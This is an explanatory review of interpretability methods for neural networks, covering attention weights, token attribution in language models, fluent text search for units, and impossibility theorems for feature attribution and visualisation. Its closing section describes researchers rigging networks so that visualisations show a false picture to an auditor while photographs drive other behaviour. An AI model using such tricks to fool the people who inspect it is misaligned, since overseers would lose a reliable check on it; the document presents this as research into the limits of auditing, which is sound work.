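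Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm a theory about it. The same caution makes sense for photographs. If visualisations and photographs both suggest that a unit detects dogs' faces, a researcher can test this by measuring how the unit responds to new photographs of dogs, some with the eyes covered and others with the ears covered.

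## Do the same problems arise in language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. From these it computes a score for every token that could come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can, so gradient methods work on the embeddings instead. The path used by integrated gradients then runs through mixtures of embeddings that match no token. Deleting "bit" from "The dog bit the man" leaves an odd string, so the model's output may change as much because the string is odd as because "bit" is missing. An image classifier's output may likewise change because a half-blackened photograph is odd.

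An answer also consists of many tokens, so someone has to decide what to explain. Sarpong and Commey list the score of one token, the probability of the whole answer, and whether the answer is correct. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) adds another choice, which is whether to count the model's own earlier words as input. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". When the model generates "Paris", the word "France" is already in both the question and the unfinished answer. A map may rightly give most of the importance to the model's own "France", but that doesn't help a user who wants to know what in the question led to the answer. The same method gives different maps depending on whether the model's earlier words count as input, and published methods often leave this choice unstated.

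*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the generated words, so it also credits the question for the "France" in the answer. The paper added this step to five existing methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Results improved by 11% on average across the 40 comparisons that altered the prompt and measured the effect, and they improved in every one.

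### Attention weights as explanations

Many language models contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In the simplest case, the layer computes

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the network's representation of position $t$, and the weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1. The weights look like a ready-made feature-importance map, and many researchers used them as one.

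Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words matter to a prediction. They used networks that read a text in both directions and then apply one attention layer, on tasks that included judging film reviews and detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. They ranked the words by attention and by gradient, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.37 for film reviews. Shuffling the attention weights among the words often barely changed the prediction.

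Finally, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the network had detected the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

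Jain and Wallace suspected that the cause was the mixing of information between words before the attention layer. The representation at "was" may already contain information about "waste". If every position held the same information, any set of weights would give the same average. In networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 for film reviews.

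In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had fitted their alternative attention weights separately to each text, rather than obtaining them from a trained network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy the original network's predictions while using different attention. On film reviews, the new network's attention was very different, yet its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original.

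They then gave each network's weights to a simpler network that sees one word at a time, to find out whether the weights pointed to useful words. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

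So the original weights carry information about which words matter for the task. This makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against treating attention as the one true account of a prediction. The rival network doesn't refute the original's map either, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Planted clues test faithfulness more directly, and attention did badly on this test in the beer-review experiment by Zhou, Booth and colleagues.

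Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. Current models also have no single attention map. Even the small Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, each with 32 sets of attention weights, called heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as still contested and notes that the early studies mostly used classifiers rather than models that write text.

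A more practical approach is to treat attention weights as raw data and use experiments to determine how to interpret them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does this by removing parts of the text to learn how much each attention head should count. The result predicts the effect of further removals about as well as methods that need much more computation.

### Token importance in large language models

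In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) describe a fault in two common tests, the gradual versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The tests use each token's importance score as the probability of keeping or removing that token, then measure how far the model's predictions shift. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients, and did better on the sufficiency test (0.132 to 0.089).

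Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of two tokens on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.5, which keep 70% on average without changing the tokens' ranking.

With this correction, they compared eight methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The five tasks were two kinds of sentiment classification, yes-or-no questions, questions about why things happen in stories, and writing biographies. On the sufficiency test, every method beat random scores on average for both models, but no method clearly led. On one model, value zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time and reruns the model, ranked first on three tasks and last of the eight on biographies.

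On the comprehensiveness test, random scores for the same model averaged 0.499, level with integrated gradients and slightly better than the plain gradient (0.490) and gradient times input (0.493). The best method reached only 0.520.

That method was Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and had the best average for both models. But for the other model, its lead came entirely from the yes-or-no questions, where all the scores were several times larger than on most other tasks. Averaged over the remaining four tasks, value zeroing (0.568) and the last layer's attention (0.567) both scored higher than Grad-ELLM (0.550).

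Other recent papers also tend to rank their own methods first. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method did best on every model and task and that integrated gradients and attention did poorly, but it used the kind of test that Huang and Chan found biased. *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the highest-scoring tokens and found that its method always ranked first or second. On hate speech, masking the tokens chosen by integrated gradients also caused a large drop in accuracy, but those tokens were mostly explicit slurs, and integrated gradients missed words whose importance depended on context. Huang and Chan give a similar example from a film review containing "very little positive", where other methods tended to highlight "positive" or words near it.

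All these tests judge a method by removing text and rerunning the model, which users could simply do themselves. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes this approach, called occlusion, in a comparison on six language models. A part of the prompt counts as important if the original answer becomes much less probable without it. Removing each token of a 1,000-token prompt in turn takes 1,000 extra runs, but removing each of ten paragraphs takes only ten. Occlusion also needs no access to gradients or attention, which companies usually don't provide for their models.

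The main weakness of measuring importance by deletion is that it can miss redundant information. If a prompt states a fact twice, deleting either statement alone may change nothing, so both appear unimportant. The results for value zeroing also suggest that the effects of blanking single tokens don't reliably predict the effect of blanking many at once.

### Training a model to handle missing text

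Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary training makes both gradient and removal methods unreliable. Such training doesn't ensure that gradients accurately predict the effect of removing a word, and it doesn't prepare the model for the zeros or other fillers that removal methods put in the word's place.

Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring text in which a special mask token has replaced a random share of the tokens. The mask therefore comes to mean that no information is available at that position. If $\ell_y$ is the model's score for output token $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ masked, the importance they want to measure is

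$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

The model has 8 billion parameters and also includes a layer of labelled concepts. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. So this kind of training doesn't ruin a model's performance, though the comparison doesn't show how much masking alone lowers the score.

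The training makes masking a fair intervention, but the displayed scores come from integrated gradients with the mask as baseline. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, because each token in training is either present or masked. Madsen and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the whole path as states the model was trained on. Masking each token and rerunning the model would avoid the intermediate states, which the model wasn't trained on. The paper's four measures of interpretability all concern concepts, so they don't test whether the token scores predict the effect of masking.

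Even with a valid mask, researchers must still choose what counts as removing a word, because a model trained to fill gaps can often guess it. In "Paris is the capital [mask] France", the model can easily infer "of", so masking that word has little effect on the output, even if the model uses the word when it is there. The conditional rule for Shapley values raises the same dispute about whether a predictable feature should get credit.

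### Searching for text that excites a unit

Activation maximisation needs to change the input in small steps, which tokens don't allow. One solution is to let each position hold a mixture, such as 70% "dog" and 30% "cat", and gradually push the mixture towards a single word. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that Poerner, Roth and Schütze had moderate success with this on small models in 2018, but that it failed on the larger model BERT. Searching over embeddings can also fail, because the real token nearest to the best embedding may barely activate the unit.

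Thompson and colleagues search over real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest replacements:

1. Start with 12 random tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would help at each position, and keep the 512 most promising for each.
3. Make 32 copies of the text, each with one token replaced by one of these candidates.
4. Run the model on every copy and keep the best.
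5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 300 times.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{56}$ possible texts of this length, and almost all of them are gibberish. As with images, a search that rewards only the unit's response has no reason to stay among the readable ones. Thompson and colleagues therefore maximise

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

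where $f(t)$ is the unit's response to the text, $n$ is its length, and $p$ is the probability a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Improbable tokens lower the total, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. No single value suits every unit, so the program runs eight values side by side and restarts the search every 30 rounds to escape poor local peaks.

The table shows three results for one neuron in Pythia-12B. Perplexity measures how hard the text is to predict, and is about 40 for a typical 12-token passage.

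| Text found | Perplexity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 57 | 4.61 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 642 | 6.00 |
| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 14,559 | 6.78 |

The fluency penalty makes the text more readable but weakens the neuron's response. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found a similar trade-off when searching for a prompt that has the same effect as a given one. A fluency penalty reduced the number of strange tokens but made the match worse. The words shared between strings in the table are more informative than any single string, and suggest that the neuron responds when a word like "unscathed" is about to follow.

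Another neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which rarely occur in ordinary text. These phrases accounted for only its strongest responses, above about 5, while many unrelated texts produced weaker ones. The search was also unreliable, as the best response it found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 random starts. For a neuron in an early layer, the researchers could identify no theme in the results.

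In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 205 directions from sparse autoencoders. For 95% of the directions, the method's texts produced a stronger response than the best examples from a large collection of ordinary text. But the researchers accepted texts with a perplexity of up to about 8,100, so some of the texts that beat the ordinary examples may be far from ordinary language. When Thompson and colleagues set a limit of about 400 and targeted random directions inside Pythia-12B, passages from a collection of 100 million tokens produced slightly stronger responses than the texts found by the search.

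### How researchers label units now

Researchers mostly label a unit by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. The units are often sparse-autoencoder directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers could extract these from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. But Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random seeds find different directions, and that random ones do as well on some tests. In Steerling-8B, training ties directions to more than 33,000 labelled concepts from the start, but someone still has to check that each label fits.

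Real passages are easy to read and need no search, but they can mislead in the same way as a unit's strongest photographs. For one direction that Graham and colleagues studied, the top passages suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the search found stronger responses to famous people from the past. For another, the automatic description on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of units, was misleading. GPT-4o failed to write text that excited this direction strongly, even when given the description and the top passages. The search found, without using either, that the direction responded mostly to the number "1".

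## What has been proved about the limits of both kinds of explanation?

Several groups have proved that no explanation method of a certain kind can be guaranteed to work, even if its calculations are perfect. Experiments can show that a method failed on some networks, but they can't rule out that a better one would succeed. Each proof finds either two models that get the same explanation but behave differently, or two equally good models that no single explanation can fit.

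### The same score for opposite behaviour

Consider two models with a single input. One is $f(x) = x$. The other rises twice as fast and then turns down:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give $x$ a score of 1 in both models, because $x$ is the only feature. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$, so a loan applicant who took the positive score as advice to increase $x$ would get a lower output from $g$.

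*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this to models with many features. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score its function would get alone. The theorem holds when the feature can vary continuously around the input, at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, and the class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size usually are.

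Under these assumptions, one can choose any behaviour near the input and any number, and some model in the class will have that behaviour and give the feature that number as its score. Now suppose a user has to decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the user's chance of being right about the rising model they handle worst, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the same for falling models. Then

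$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1, so no way of reading the feature-importance scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The same holds for deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. A trial either applies a criterion or drops it, whereas the theorem needs features with more than a few possible values. But zero scores can mislead for on-off features too. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a model of this kind, shown here with one choice of its adjustable constant:

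| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose all four inputs are equally likely and we want to explain the output for (1, 1). The average output is 0. Learning the first feature raises the expected output from 0 to 1 if we don't yet know the second, and lowers it from 2 to 1 if we do. These effects cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, and the second's is 1. Yet switching off the first feature would change the output from 1 to 3, while switching off the second would leave it unchanged.

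In the example with $f$ and $g$, SHAP and integrated gradients correctly give 1 as the change in output from the baseline. The error lies in using that number to answer a different question. Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but it doesn't show that. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to tell whether a model responds to a small enough change, though it can fail for larger ones.

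They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model. For $f$ and $g$, evaluating each model at 1 and at 1.01 is enough. Larger questions need more evaluations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the models whose output can move that much, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so 20 pixels would take hundreds of millions. Brute force is therefore practical for a few columns of a loan application, but not for a whole photograph.

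### No fixed ranking fits models that disagree

The *Attribution Impossibility* theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns rankings of features across several models. Suppose two equally accurate credit models use income and the ratio of debt to income. Model A gives income the higher score, and model B gives it to the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues would like a ranking to be:

- faithful, so that it agrees with the scores of whichever model it explains;
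- stable, so that it is the same for both models;
- complete, so that it puts one feature of every pair ahead of the other. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models. But model B gives the debt ratio the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to model B. A stable ranking that puts the debt ratio first isn't faithful to model A, for the same reason.

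The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Lean confirmed that the contradiction needs only the assumption that two models rank the features in opposite orders. It also exposed two inconsistencies in the original assumptions behind their other, quantitative results. But Lean can't check whether real models rank features in opposite orders.

Correlation matters because it can lead equally good models to rank features in different orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that this must happen if two correlated features are interchangeable in the data, the training procedure treats them alike, and their scores almost never tie. Each feature then ranks higher in half of the trained models. The argument about ties is informal, and real features are rarely interchangeable. In their simulations, features with equal effects swapped places about half the time,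 whether their correlation was 0.5 or 0.95, but features with unequal effects never swapped, even at 0.95. So the paper's headline claim, that no ranking of correlated features can have all three properties, is too broad. It holds when good models rank the features in opposite orders, as retrained models did in many of the public datasets the researchers surveyed.

Any published ranking must therefore lack at least one of stability, completeness and faithfulness. Ranking the features separately for each model, as a refusal letter requires, makes the ranking unstable. Averaging the scores over retrained models leaves ties, so the ranking is incomplete. Using one fixed order for all models makes the ranking unfaithful, and for interchangeable features it contradicts half of the models.

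Caraker and colleagues conclude that only two families of methods exist: methods that explain single models and methods that average over many. They acknowledge that this conclusion covers only methods that output one definite ranking. A lender could instead report that income ranked first in 11 of 20 retrained models, which is more informative than reporting a tie.

### What the highest and lowest responses leave open

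Geirhos and colleagues studied what a viewer could learn from activation maximisation if the search were perfect, so that the viewer knew exactly which images give a unit's highest and lowest responses, and how strong those responses are. The viewer must then predict the unit's response to some other image. Guessing the midpoint between the two known responses is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers prove that for many kinds of function, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

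Two rising curves show why:

$$r(x) = x^{10}, \qquad s(x) = 1 - (1 - x)^{10}$$

Both curves have their minimum, 0, at $x = 0$ and their maximum, 1, at $x = 1$. But $r$ stays near 0 and jumps late, while $s$ jumps early. At $x = 0.5$, $r$ is 0.001 and $s$ is 0.999. A viewer who knows only the end points must make the same guess for both curves, so for at least one of them the guess is off by at least 0.499, almost half the range. In the version that Geirhos and colleagues use in their proof, the curves are made of straight pieces and their values at the halfway point are exactly 0 and 1.

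They worked through a series of stronger assumptions about the unit:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can they reliably predict a response, even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| The network minimises its average error on some data | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
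| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers leave out partial successes. For a convex function, the researchers prove only that the error can be at least a quarter of the range, so a viewer might do better than by guessing the midpoint. A tight limit on the slope also helps. If a response rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and its slope can't exceed 1, it must be a straight line, and the viewer can predict it exactly. Once the slope can reach 2, no prediction is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint.

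The result for weighted sums is surprising, because these are the simplest models with more than one input. Take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and two units that respond with

$$0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2)$$

For both units, the best image has the first pixel bright and the second dark, and the worst image is the reverse. But when both pixels are bright, one unit responds with 0.99 and the other with 0.01. The pictures show the sign of each weight but not its size, as in the earlier three-pixel example. This failure depends on limiting each pixel separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could make a weighted sum predictable, since the best image can then be proportional to the weights.

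The argument also extends to a unit's most activating photographs. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near those points. Photographs help people more than synthetic pictures do, but they don't provide a guarantee either.

### Many models fit one summary

Feature-importance maps and activation-maximisation pictures are short summaries, whereas a model has an output for every possible image. Unless we already know a lot about the model, many different models will fit the same map or picture.

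Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this idea into a general definition. They start with all the functions in some class that make the same prediction for the input, then keep only those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one. They measure complexity by how well functions in the set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on random inputs.

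The gradient is informative if we know that a model is linear, because its prediction and gradient at one input then determine the whole function. It is not informative if we know only that the model is differentiable, because we can bend any function in the original set in a tiny region around the input until it has the required slope, without changing its values at the other inputs. Similarly, we can learn almost nothing about the steady rise of the earlier function $x + 0.01\sin(200x)$ from its slope at one point.

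SHAP values fail the same test when the model could be any decision tree, but pass it when the tree is shallow. Gradients pass when the model's slopes and curvature are small enough, which gives a theoretical reason to train smoother networks. A developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input.

Günther and colleagues prove that after a gradient at one input rules out some functions, the remaining ones can still match random labels elsewhere just as well as before. Their conclusion that explanations of single predictions give no tangible information about complex models is too strong, because the gradient rules out every function with a different slope at that input, and someone who only needs that slope has learned it exactly.

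Taimeskhanov and Garreau blame the requirements researchers place on explanations. They keep linearity but drop completeness and the rule that a feature the model doesn't use must score zero. They first choose scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other models from these functions. In the simplest version, with two inputs between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies.

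This doesn't solve the problem with $f$ and $g$. If we add a second input that both models ignore, the first input still scores 1 in both at $x = 1$. For $f$, the ignored input scores ½, which could mislead a user in a new way. Other choices for the box functions give other methods, but each score is still only a summary of the model.

### Are the counterexamples rare in practice?

The main objection to these theorems is that they describe worst cases. One bad model is enough to rule out a guarantee, but ordinary training might hardly ever produce such a model.

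Létoffé and colleagues respond to a related criticism, that the known counterexamples to SHAP are few and artificial. They prove that misleading scores occur for arbitrarily many on-off classifiers, and also for models whose output changes smoothly and at a limited rate, so limiting that rate doesn't remove the problem. The proofs don't establish how common the problem is in trained networks, because arbitrarily many examples can still be a tiny share of all models.

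Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often a score has the wrong sign, using a simple family of curves such as $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They report that at $x = 1$, the score and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of these models. But this percentage depends on the baseline more than their stated conditions suggest. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 equally often, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so the signs differ in about 31% of models. If the baseline is always 0.8, which also meets the stated conditions, the score is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the signs differ in only about 2%.

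Their experiments are a better reply, because they used ordinary trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections, and explained 20 test examples for each network. They then checked whether the scores could predict two things:

- whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would increase the output more;
- whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

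SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

So the failures also occur in models that weren't specially constructed. The networks were small, though, and the image tests used ten randomly chosen single pixels per example. Changing one pixel may barely affect the output, so these results don't show whether a map can identify an important region, such as a watermark.

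For visualisations, the evidence on how often the worst case occurs is weaker. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but they do not establish how often this happens. People who see visualisations do predict some responses better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with their results, because a viewer's assumptions may happen to be right for a particular unit even though they would be wrong for another function with the same best and worst images. They know of no way to tell in advance whether a viewer's assumptions are right for a given unit.

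The objection also assumes that nobody is trying to produce a worst case. Geirhos and colleagues built one into Inception-V1 by adding a detector that outputs $E = 1$ for photographs and $E = 0$ for the images that arise during activation maximisation. If $d$ is the response of a unit for doughnuts, $u$ is the response of a unit for feathers, and $k$ is a large number, the new unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(d - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u + kE - k)$$

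For a photograph, the first term is zero, so the unit responds to feathers. During the search, the second term is zero instead and the unit responds to doughnuts, so its visualisation shows a doughnut. The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer, so that each one's visualisation showed another unit's picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the design, they could make the visualisation show any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

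Researchers made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without reducing the network's accuracy. They added units that stay inactive for photographs but respond to the much stronger activations that activation maximisation produces, so they didn't need a detector to tell photographs from visualisations.

Both tricks require control over the network and assume that the auditor uses a fixed visualisation method. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether such deception will become a realistic threat. Ordinary training would rarely produce such a network, but an auditor who suspects that a developer is hiding something can't rely on that.
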